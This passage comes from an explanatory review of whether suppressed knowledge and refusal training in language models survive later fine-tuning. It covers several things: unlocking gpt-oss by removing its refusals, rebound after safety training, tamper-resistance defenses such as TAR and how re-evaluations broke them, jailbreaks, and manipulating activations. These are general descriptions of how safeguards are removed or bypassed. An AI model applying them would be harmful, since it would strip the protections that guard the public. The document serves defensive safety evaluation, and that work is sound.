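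The most useful single measurement may be the squared gradient of the right answer's logit with respect to the weights. In the one-feature model, it equals *a*², which determines how fast the model learns at any given score. The Fisher information in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also uses squared gradients, but that measure depends on the answer's current probability, so it can change even if the feature doesn't.

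Never-trained models should go through the same suppression and measurements. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes testing whether features can be restored without retraining a model from scratch, which would save a lot of computation. But in Jung and colleagues' experiment, the never-trained classifier accounted for most of the accuracy that the matrix appeared to restore.

All the models would then relearn from the same score with the same data. If stronger features make relearning easier, copies that have them should need less training. Even a strong correlation could have another cause, such as damage elsewhere in the network. To check, the researchers could take a copy with a strengthened feature and scale that feature back to its original size during relearning. If the copy then lost its advantage, the stronger feature would probably be the cause.

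## Refusal training

Refusal training targets a model's behavior, not its knowledge. If later training undoes the refusals, the model becomes willing to answer again, and its test scores can rise sharply without any gain in skill. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of questions correctly but refuses 95% of them at random. It scores 3%. Once it stops refusing, it scores 60% with the same knowledge.

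Refusal training also needs a different test of "easier to relearn." The original model may already answer harmful requests, in which case it needs no training to become compliant and there is no baseline for measuring savings. The useful comparison is to train the original and the refusal-trained model on the same harmful data and see which one ends up more harmful or more capable.

### What gpt-oss could do once it stopped refusing

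Before releasing gpt-oss, a language model with publicly available weights, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

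The largest change was on a set of free-response questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer and the biology version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The released model had refused few questions on the other biology tests in OpenAI's own set. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, though the training also included biology questions.

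In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test tasks. Specialized training raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version solved anything in simulated computer networks without hints. These results are what we would expect if removing refusals mainly exposes skills that a model already has. But the two subjects also differ in other ways, and browsing was of little use for the hacking challenges.

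OpenAI had also halved the amount of some biology-related pretraining data. To see whether this mattered, the researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have removed little. The study doesn't include a version of gpt-oss from before refusal training, so it can't show whether learning to refuse and then unlearning it leaves a model more capable.

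### Starting from aligned or original weights

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model usually start from aligned weights, which have already been through safety training. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the original weights are a better starting point. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 customer examples, which mixed math problems with harmful requests and answers. Three runs started from weights trained on different amounts of safety data. A fourth started from the original weights and added 1,000 safety examples to the customer data. The table shows the percentage of replies to new harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmful.

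| Starting point | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, 1,000 safety examples | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| Aligned, 5,000 safety examples | 3.3 | 22.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| Aligned, 10,000 safety examples | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| Original, safety examples mixed in | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

The run from the original weights looks far safer, but only that run received safety examples during customer fine-tuning, when they could counteract the harmful ones. It used as many examples in total as the first run, so the two differ mainly in order, with the harmful data coming last in the first run. We need to compare against a run that trains the original weights on customer data alone, but the table doesn't include one.

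SafeInstruct, an earlier method that adds safety examples while fine-tuning aligned weights, is a closer match. It scored 6.4, 30.9 and 53.7 at the three harmful shares, still well above the run from the original weights. This is some evidence that aligned weights are a worse starting point, although the two runs may have used different amounts of safety data.

The three aligned runs are easier to compare with one another. With 10% harmful data, ten times as much safety training cut the harmful score from 48.1 to 16.2. The benefit shrank as the harmful share grew, and at 50% the two larger safety datasets did about equally well. More refusal training therefore made the model harder to corrupt, or at worst made no difference. With 10% harmful data, the aligned models also solved fewer math problems after fine-tuning, 40% to 43% compared with 48% for the model that started from the original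 weights.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the opposite pattern in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The researchers call this effect rebound. They also found it when they trained models to write positive movie reviews and then negative ones.

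A faster decline in safety means little by itself, because a safer model has more safety to lose. But the one-feature model with an unchanged feature can't explain why the safer model ended up less safe. On that account, the safer model has to pass through the point where the other started, so it can never become the less safe of the two. The extra safe answers must have changed something besides the probability of a safe reply. They may have sharpened a feature, as the contrastive-feature explanation proposes. But the safe and unsafe answers came from the same dataset, so the extra examples may just have taught the model to answer that kind of question fluently. The experiment also had no model without safety training, since every model had seen at least 1,000 safe answers.

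Ji and colleagues explain rebound by comparing datasets to springs joined end to end. Pretraining data is a very stiff spring because there is so much of it, and safety data is a weak one that stretches first when further training pulls on the model. This would explain why a little fine-tuning can undo safety training. But a larger safety dataset should be a stiffer spring and stretch more slowly, and that prediction fits Ham and colleagues' results better than it fits rebound.

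Returning a model to an earlier state may be easy in general. Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained the copies on one another's outputs. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse. The pattern held for general instructions as well as safety data, so it is not specific to refusals.

### When all refusals sound alike

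Uniform refusals are another possible cause of rebound. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how each fine-tuning step changes the probability of a safe reply. It becomes simple if every reply is a single word, refusals and compliant replies share no words, training on one word doesn't affect the others, and the harmful data matches the model's own compliant replies:

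speed at which the refusal logit falls = *s* × (*R* + *C*)

Here *s* is the probability of refusing, *R* is the chance that two refusals drawn from the model use the same word, and *C* is the same chance for two compliant replies. The equation is the one-feature equation with *R* + *C* in place of *a*². If *C* is 0.1 and refusals are varied enough that *R* is 0.2, *R* + *C* is 0.3. If nearly all refusals use the same word and *R* is 0.8, the sum is 0.9, and harmful training undoes the refusals three times as fast. Repetitive safety data could therefore speed up reversal, as a sharper feature would, without changing how well the model recognizes harmful requests.

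Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data and found changes in speed consistent with this prediction. Their models returned quickly to baseline however much safety training they had received. A quick return is a weaker effect than Ji and colleagues report, because it doesn't leave the model below a less aligned one.

They also found savings in the other direction. After later fine-tuning had weakened a model's safe behavior, the model relearned it substantially faster than it had first learned it. So refusals, like suppressed skills, can leave traces in the weights.

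In a cleaner test of rebound, researchers would first train the original model to answer ordinary questions, so that fluency couldn't explain the result. They would then give one copy refusal training and another the same amount of harmless training. Finally, they would train both copies on the same harmful data, tracking their harmfulness scores and their skill on questions that neither copy refuses.

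### When harmless training removes safety

Safety training can also fail without any harmful data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) began with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. The researchers made it safer by training it to produce activations that probes would class as harmless, and kept updating the probes as the model changed. They then fine-tuned the resulting models, and the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the same 400 conversations. The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 dangerous requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

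| Model | Before fine-tuning | Harmless conversations only | 20% to 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aligned model | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Probe-trained model | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.76 |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations removed the probe-trained model's safety but barely affected the ordinary model's. The other probe-trained models also lost their safety, with one model's score rising from 0.08 to 0.91. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that probe training was only a small update to a compliant model and that further fine-tuning overrode it. The compliant model had scored 0.76 on the same requests, with a slightly different version of the AI judge, so a score of 0.83 looks more like a return to the starting point than a rise beyond it. However, the study doesn't report giving the compliant model the same harmless fine-tuning.

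Another possible explanation is that harmless conversations gave the probe-trained models practice in writing clear, useful answers without teaching them to refuse. These models declined outright at most 1% of the time. More often they mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, gave an answer with no usable content or produced garbled text. This would also explain the odd result in the table that the probe-trained model became more harmful after harmless conversations than after harmful ones.

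The ordinary model's stability may depend on the conversations used to fine-tune it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmless questions, paired with either the dataset's answers or answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers damaged its safety much less, and after one pass through them its safety had improved. The harm seems to come more from new content than from fine-tuning itself. The harmless conversations in the probe study came from aligned language models, so they may have contained little that was new to Llama.

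### Models that comply but still register harm

A model that has stopped refusing may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples until they complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. They then trained probes on each model's activations for 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In the late layers, the probes had an AUROC above 0.97, nearly the same as before the harmful fine-tuning.

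Harmful fine-tuning therefore did not have to erase this information to make the models comply. But Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so the result doesn't show that the original refusal mechanism survived. A probe can also use differences in topic or wording that have no effect on whether the model refuses. Because AUROC was so close to its maximum of 1, the test could hardly detect whether safety training had made a feature more distinct.

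The information may not come from safety training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested two LLaMA models that had only been pretrained. Simple classifiers using the models' activations could tell desirable statements from undesirable ones with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 kinds of behavior. Those statements are not requests for malicious code, so a better control would be to probe the versions of Tian and colleagues' models from before safety training. In the probe-training study, too, harmfulness was about as readable after safety training as in the compliant starting model.

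Harmful fine-tuning seems to break the link between this information and the reply, and it can do so across subjects. In one of Tian and colleagues' models, harmful examples unrelated to programming weakened refusals of malicious-code requests more than harmful programming examples did. This resembles the shared inhibitor that Qian and colleagues propose, which training on part of a forget set can switch off for the rest of the set.

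A model can also begin with a refusal and then produce harmful content. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 requests for which one fine-tuned model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. The model still produced harmful content in 22 cases. A test based only on the first words of a reply would have overestimated how much of the safety training remained.

### Does training a behavior make its opposite easier to call up?

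Some theories hold that safety training prepares the way for the behavior it discourages. They mostly concern prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. Wolf and colleagues describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved source, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

They assume that α, the weight of the bad source, is above zero and that the bad source misbehaves whatever the prompt. They also assume that its text differs from the good source's text by at least a certain amount per sentence, which they call distinguishability, β. Each sentence typical of the bad source then multiplies the odds in that source's favor by at least e^β on average. Leaving out some smaller terms, a prompt of this length is enough to make the bad source dominate:

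number of sentences = log(1/α) / β

Safety training lowers α, which makes the required prompt longer. If it also teaches the model to separate good behavior from bad more sharply, β rises, which makes the prompt shorter. Suppose α starts at 1% and β grows fivefold. To keep the required length the same, log(1/α) must also grow fivefold, so α has to fall to one in 10 billion.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2 13B as in the pretrained version. Yet the pretrained model began to misbehave after one sentence of bad text, while the chat model took about three. This suggests that the fall in α outweighed the rise in β. The estimates are rough, because the researchers used fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the bad source and formatted the prompts differently for the two versions. They leave open their conjecture that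 safety training makes bad behavior more accessible.

Cleo Nardo proposed a broader claim, the "Waluigi effect", in a 2023 essay and named it after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. The reply *thoughts on the waluigi effect* summarizes it as the claim that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite. The argument assumes that a language model is a mixture of possible characters and that each prompt or reply shifts the weights among them. Rules often appear in texts about people who break them, and once a text has defined a character in detail, it takes little more to define that character's opposite. In fiction, a hero often turns out to be a villain in disguise, while the reverse is less common. The LessWrong wiki entry *waluigi effect* lists this kind of plot among the causes and counts most jailbreaks (prompts that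 get around a chatbot's safety training) as examples.

The reply accepts part of this but argues that the effect should not occur when a simple property and its opposite are both already common in the training data. Pretraining data contains plenty of polite and rude text, for instance, so training a model to be polite gives it no new information about rudeness.

The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model against a behavior makes that behavior easier to elicit. Jailbreaks are weak evidence for it because they show only that the behavior can still be elicited, and a model that never learned to refuse needs no jailbreak. Llama 2 is evidence against the claim, since the version without safety training was easier to push into unwanted behavior. If we extend the claim to retraining, rebound supports it, but more safety training mostly made Ham and colleagues' aligned models harder to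 corrupt. Neither study gave the same harmful data to a model without safety training, so neither can show that learning to refuse makes a model easier to corrupt than one that never learned.

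## What tamper-resistance tests can and cannot establish

How easily a suppressed skill returns matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, refuse to fine-tune on suspicious data and close accounts. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that developers lose these controls once the weights are public. Any remaining protection has to be built into the weights, where an attacker can change it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

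Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes. No safeguard survives unlimited changes, because someone with enough data and computing power could train the skill into any model. A claim of resistance therefore needs to specify the limits of the attack. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. For a model, the limits apply to the attacker's data, training steps and methods. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the usual measure is the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands before the dangerous capability returns.

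### TAR and its re-evaluation

The best-known claim of this kind came from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, first suppresses a subject and then rehearses attacks on the result. In each of 750 rounds, the training program simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusts the weights so that similar attacks will achieve less. A second term in the loss keeps the model's other abilities close to what they were. (Without that term, a developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.)

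How the researchers defined a failed attack affected how long the resistance lasted. When they rewarded a high loss for the simulated attacker, the loss rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps but stayed low later. They got resistance through all 64 steps by instead rewarding predictions spread evenly over the possible next tokens. The table gives their results for biosecurity questions from WMDP, on which guessing scores 25%.

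| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attacks | Biosecurity after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The last column shows the average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. TAR also resisted fine-tuning in chemistry and cybersecurity, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

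Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on a released TAR model, using the original code and five random seeds per attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the reruns, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

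Modest changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed consistently. Much of TAR's resistance seems to have come from unstable training in the first few steps, similar to the early explosion that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid. Fine-tuning on the retain set also restored most of the biosecurity score, although that text should not have taught the model the answers. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test but, without any retraining, scored above 45% when the questions came in Llama's usual chat format and graders read the whole reply. A later version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

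Averaging over attacks had helped to hide these weaknesses. Suppose 24 of 28 attacks leave a model at 25% and four bring it to 65%. The average is 31%, which looks like success, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks, 20 of which applied the same approach to the same dataset with different settings. It claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised paper claims hundreds and acknowledges that resistance varies with the type of fine-tuning and the learning rate.

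### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who only change the prompt, and two later audits suggest that this leaves out too much. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried well-known jailbreaks on models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test and the attack. Kuo and colleagues note that pretrained models already hold a great deal of harmful knowledge, whereas such defenses are designed on the assumption that a model has to learn harmful behavior through fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same objection and adds that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining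 it.

If a prompt can bring out a suppressed skill, the model never lost it. The number of steps needed to retrain the model in a fine-tuning test then measures only how hard it is to recover the skill by that one method.

Researchers are now building standard benchmarks for tampering because separate studies use attacks too different to compare. A common set of attacks would help, but several other things can still look like resistance on a benchmark.

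### Collapse mistaken for resistance

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* shows that a collapsed model can easily be mistaken for one that resists relearning. The study gave its eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same relearning budget and measured how much their accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions rose.

| What unlearning did to the model | Versions | Accuracy regained |
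|---|---|---|
| Changed almost nothing | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed the target and related subjects | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Damaged the whole model | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

The first and third groups look equally resistant in the last column, but for different reasons. The first group regained no accuracy because unlearning had not removed any. In the third group, unlearning had reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing and also ruined performance on unrelated subjects. The gradient-ascent version's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, was roughly a thousand times the original's. The RMU version's perplexity was unchanged, and it regained 27 points.

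The study also measured how much unlearning had changed the Fisher information on forget-set text. Across the eleven versions, those with larger changes tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). The damaged versions had also changed on the forget set but recovered almost nothing, so this measure can't detect collapse. They differed from the other versions in having a large change on ordinary text.

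### Unequal starting scores

Many studies report how much accuracy rises during relearning, but that rise depends on each model's starting accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes a defense, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Relearning quickly reverses changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most, so MCU steers unlearning toward the other directions. The study tested a strong existing method with and without MCU, retraining both versions on four fifths of the forgotten cybersecurity questions. The table shows accuracy on the remaining fifth, first for the main results and then for versions chosen because their starting scores were almost the same.

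| Comparison | Before relearning | After relearning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results, without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Main results, with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Matched start, without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Matched start, with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

In the main results, MCU appears to reduce the rise by 11.3 points, but the reduction is 6.6 points when the starting scores are matched. Part of the difference arises because the version without MCU started below the 25% expected from guessing. Almost 5 points of its rise only brought it up to that level, but the study counts them as recovered knowledge.

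After matching, MCU still has an advantage of about 6 points in the final scores in both comparisons. Matching hardly changes the outcome in biology, where the two versions started less than a point apart in the main results. But the held-out fifth contains only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers also tried an attack designed specifically against MCU, but in cybersecurity it raised accuracy to only 28.7%, less than ordinary relearning did.

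*Where, What, and How to Forget* matched its models at a score of about 40% before retraining them. Its own method, LOCUS, edits a small set of weights that seem responsible for the target skill. The LOCUS model recovered more slowly than the others from the same starting score, so deeper initial forgetting doesn't explain the difference. It still recovered, and the study describes the result as "delayed rather than prevented recovery."

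### One seed or one learning rate

Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can decide whether a defense appears to work. One example is RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's activations for harmful text toward random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024) states in its appendix that the method held for three passes through the attack data with one random seed and failed within a single pass with another. The study used a third seed for its reported results and gave no averages, citing this sensitivity.

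The problem persists in current work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON. In the main results, which come from one seed, RepNoise scored lower under two of the attacks, meaning less harmful output. The paper then repeats both comparisons with more seeds.

| Seed | RepNoise, attack 1 | BECON, attack 1 | RepNoise, attack 2 | BECON, attack 2 |
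|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Second | 44.4 | 24.6 | 46.2 | 33.1 |
| Third | 36.9 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| Average | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 33.4 |

BECON did better with both new seeds. Under the second attack, RepNoise still has a slightly better average, but only because its first result was so good. For security, the worst result matters more, and BECON's is about 12 points better.

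Small test sets add to the noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested one defense twice with identical settings, and its resilience score was 72 in the first run and 81 in the second. The share of refusals after the attack rose from 20% to 40%, a difference of two responses. A rival defense in the same study scored 82, which is 10 points above the first run but only 1 point above the second. Results can also vary on larger tests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the same fine-tuning gave a small Llama model a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

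An attacker can exploit this variation by trying again. If each run has a 40% chance of breaking a safeguard, a developer who tests once will usually see it hold, but an attacker who makes five runs has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of breaking it at least once.

Testing with one learning rate is risky for a similar reason. In the one-feature model, for example, rescaling the weight slows relearning only until the attacker raises the learning rate. *Representation Noising* reports, again only in the appendix, that its defense withstood the lower learning rates but failed at a higher one that still left the model able to write normally.

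### A test that stops too early

Two models' ranking on a tamper-resistance test can reverse when the relearning budget changes. Suppose two suppressed models follow the one-feature equation. Model A has a strong feature (strength 1) but deep suppression (starting logit −6). Model B has a weaker feature (strength 0.5) and shallower suppression (starting logit −2). The table shows the probability that each displays the skill.

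| Training time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 24% |
| 8 | 61% | 38% |
| 12 | 82% | 52% |

A test that stops after four units of training ranks A as more resistant, while a test of eight units ranks B higher. The short test mostly measures how far suppression lowered each model's performance, while the longer one measures how fast each model learns. A developer who relied on the short test would release A, even though an attacker can restore its suppressed capability sooner.

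A similar result appears in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, which also tracked Qwen3-8B models through a longer fine-tuning attack. The original model scored 64.8% on these biology questions.

| Steps | Gradient ascent | Representation-based method | LOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 48.2% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 55.6% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
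| 100 | 64.5% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

The gradient-ascent model starts with a lower score than the representation-based one but overtakes it within ten steps. LOCUS scores lowest throughout, 16.5 points below gradient ascent after 25 steps but only 6.1 below after 100. The gap shrinks partly because the gradient-ascent model has almost nothing left to regain. Comparing how many steps each model takes to reach the same score avoids this problem. By linear interpolation, the gradient-ascent model reaches 51.2% at about step 9 and 58.4% at about step 20, while LOCUS takes 50 and 100 steps. LOCUS therefore slows recovery by a factor of about five at both scores, which is a real improvement, but an attack of 50 or 100 steps is still short.

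The theory behind MCU also predicts delay. It estimates how much of a change relearning has reversed along one direction in the model's activations:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. When relearning has reversed 95% of a change along one direction, it has reversed only 26% along a direction with a tenth of the variance. Reaching 95% along the second direction takes ten times as many steps. According to the study, some directions might never recover, because the effects of different examples cancel out. A test with a fixed number of relearning steps can't distinguish these directions from ones that recover slowly.

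### A recent release: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's predecessor had scored 33%. The weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

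The removal therefore reversed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Performance on the test probably depends mostly on general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Some cyberattack material may also have escaped removal.

These scores describe the model before anyone trains it further, so they can't show how fast the missing skill returns. In biology, models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning far longer than models whose knowledge had been suppressed. But the filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt, and a hacking agent with web access can look up much of what its training left out.

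A relearning test would give the same cyberattack training to Kimi K3.1 Pro and to the version that scored 90.5%, then compare their scores over time. The result would be hard to interpret because the two start only 9.5 points apart. If the hacking test had 100 tasks, that gap would have a standard error of about 5 points even before training. Harder tasks that separate the two versions more clearly would give a better measurement.

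Public information about such tests has been scarce. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing what their models could do once someone had removed the safeguards. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published later that year, are an exception.

### What a sound claim has to report

A useful claim would resemble a safe's rating but also include comparisons with other models. In an invented example, testers fine-tuned a suppressed model for up to 2,000 steps on 50 million tokens of biology text that excluded the test answers. They tried 40 combinations of settings, running each five times. The best attack had the following effect.

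| Model | Before | After the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 26% | 41% |
| Never-trained | 26% | 38% |
| Original | 64% | 69% |

The suppressed model gained 15 points, but a model with no earlier knowledge gained 12 from the same text, so at most about 3 points can be attributed to leftover knowledge or some other effect of suppression. To rule out information injection, researchers have to describe the training text as well as report its quantity.

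Likewise, a suppressed model that reached 66% would exceed the original's starting score of 64% but fall short of the 69% that the original reaches with the same training. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report this comparison. They list identical scores for the undefended model before and after the attacks in all three subjects, which suggests that it received no extra training.

The suppressed and never-trained models in the example start from the same score. When models start from different scores, testers can count steps from the first score that both models reach, or choose versions with matching scores, as the MCU study did. Testers also need to show that the suppressed model can still learn other things, because otherwise its low score after the attack might be a sign that the model has collapsed.

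A wider search can only make the best attack stronger, so the result of a test depends on how much tuning the testers did. The search in this example took 400,000 training steps in total. An attacker limited to 2,000 steps could not repeat it, but could copy the winning settings if someone published them. Testers should therefore report how many training steps the whole search took and how many the winning run took, along with the worst result for the defender rather than the average.

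Training a version of the largest models without the suppressed subject is usually too expensive. Testers can instead train smaller models with and without the subject, or teach a large model invented facts and then suppress them, though results from either may not carry over to knowledge learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning the suppressed model on unrelated text costs less and can reveal surviving knowledge, but it can't show that the knowledge is gone.

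### If suppression only buys time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If suppression only delays recovery, a safety case can rely on it only while the delay lasts and only against attackers who lack the resources to continue past it.

For public weights, that is a weak basis. Suppose relearning takes one hour on rented hardware and a better defense makes it five. One person can spend the five hours and share the result, so nobody else needs to repeat the work. The attack may also get easier over time. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if a bad actor has an AI model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a matter of making the attack take more resources. A safety case for public weights should therefore be based on whether the model's capabilities after a strong relearning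 attack would be acceptable.

Slowing an attack is more useful when the developer keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning as a service. Every attacker then has to carry out the whole attack where the developer can monitor it, and a longer attack gives the developer more time to notice.

Even if a suppressed model relearned a skill faster than one never trained on it, releasing the suppressed model would not be worse than releasing the original, which needs no relearning. But faster relearning would be a reason to prefer filtered training data and to avoid adding suppression on top of filtering, where it could undo some of the benefit.

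Overshoot, where a suppressed model ends up more capable than the original after equal training, would be more serious. Suppression would then help attackers who train long enough, while still hindering people who use the model as released. The original model's score would no longer be a safe upper estimate of the risk, so developers would have to test both models after relearning and base the safety case on the more capable one.

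### Why developers still use it

Most people who misuse a model will not retrain it, and suppression can stop some of them. It can also protect against accidents. Qi and colleagues note that a safeguard too weak to stop a determined attacker may still survive ordinary fine-tuning by customers who don't mean to remove it. Tamirisa and colleagues add that under US tort law, developers have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and could be liable if criminals can easily adapt their models.

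*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* recommends using unlearning together with independent audits, monitoring and, in high-risk settings, access controls. Combining safeguards helps most when they fail independently. If suppression and a separate filter on the model's replies each stop 90% of harmful requests, and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so 10% get through. Adding a second safeguard inside the weights may not help much, because a single round of fine-tuning can weaken both. Developers who combine safeguards need to test the combination under attack, since multiplying the separate failure rates could greatly overstate the protection.
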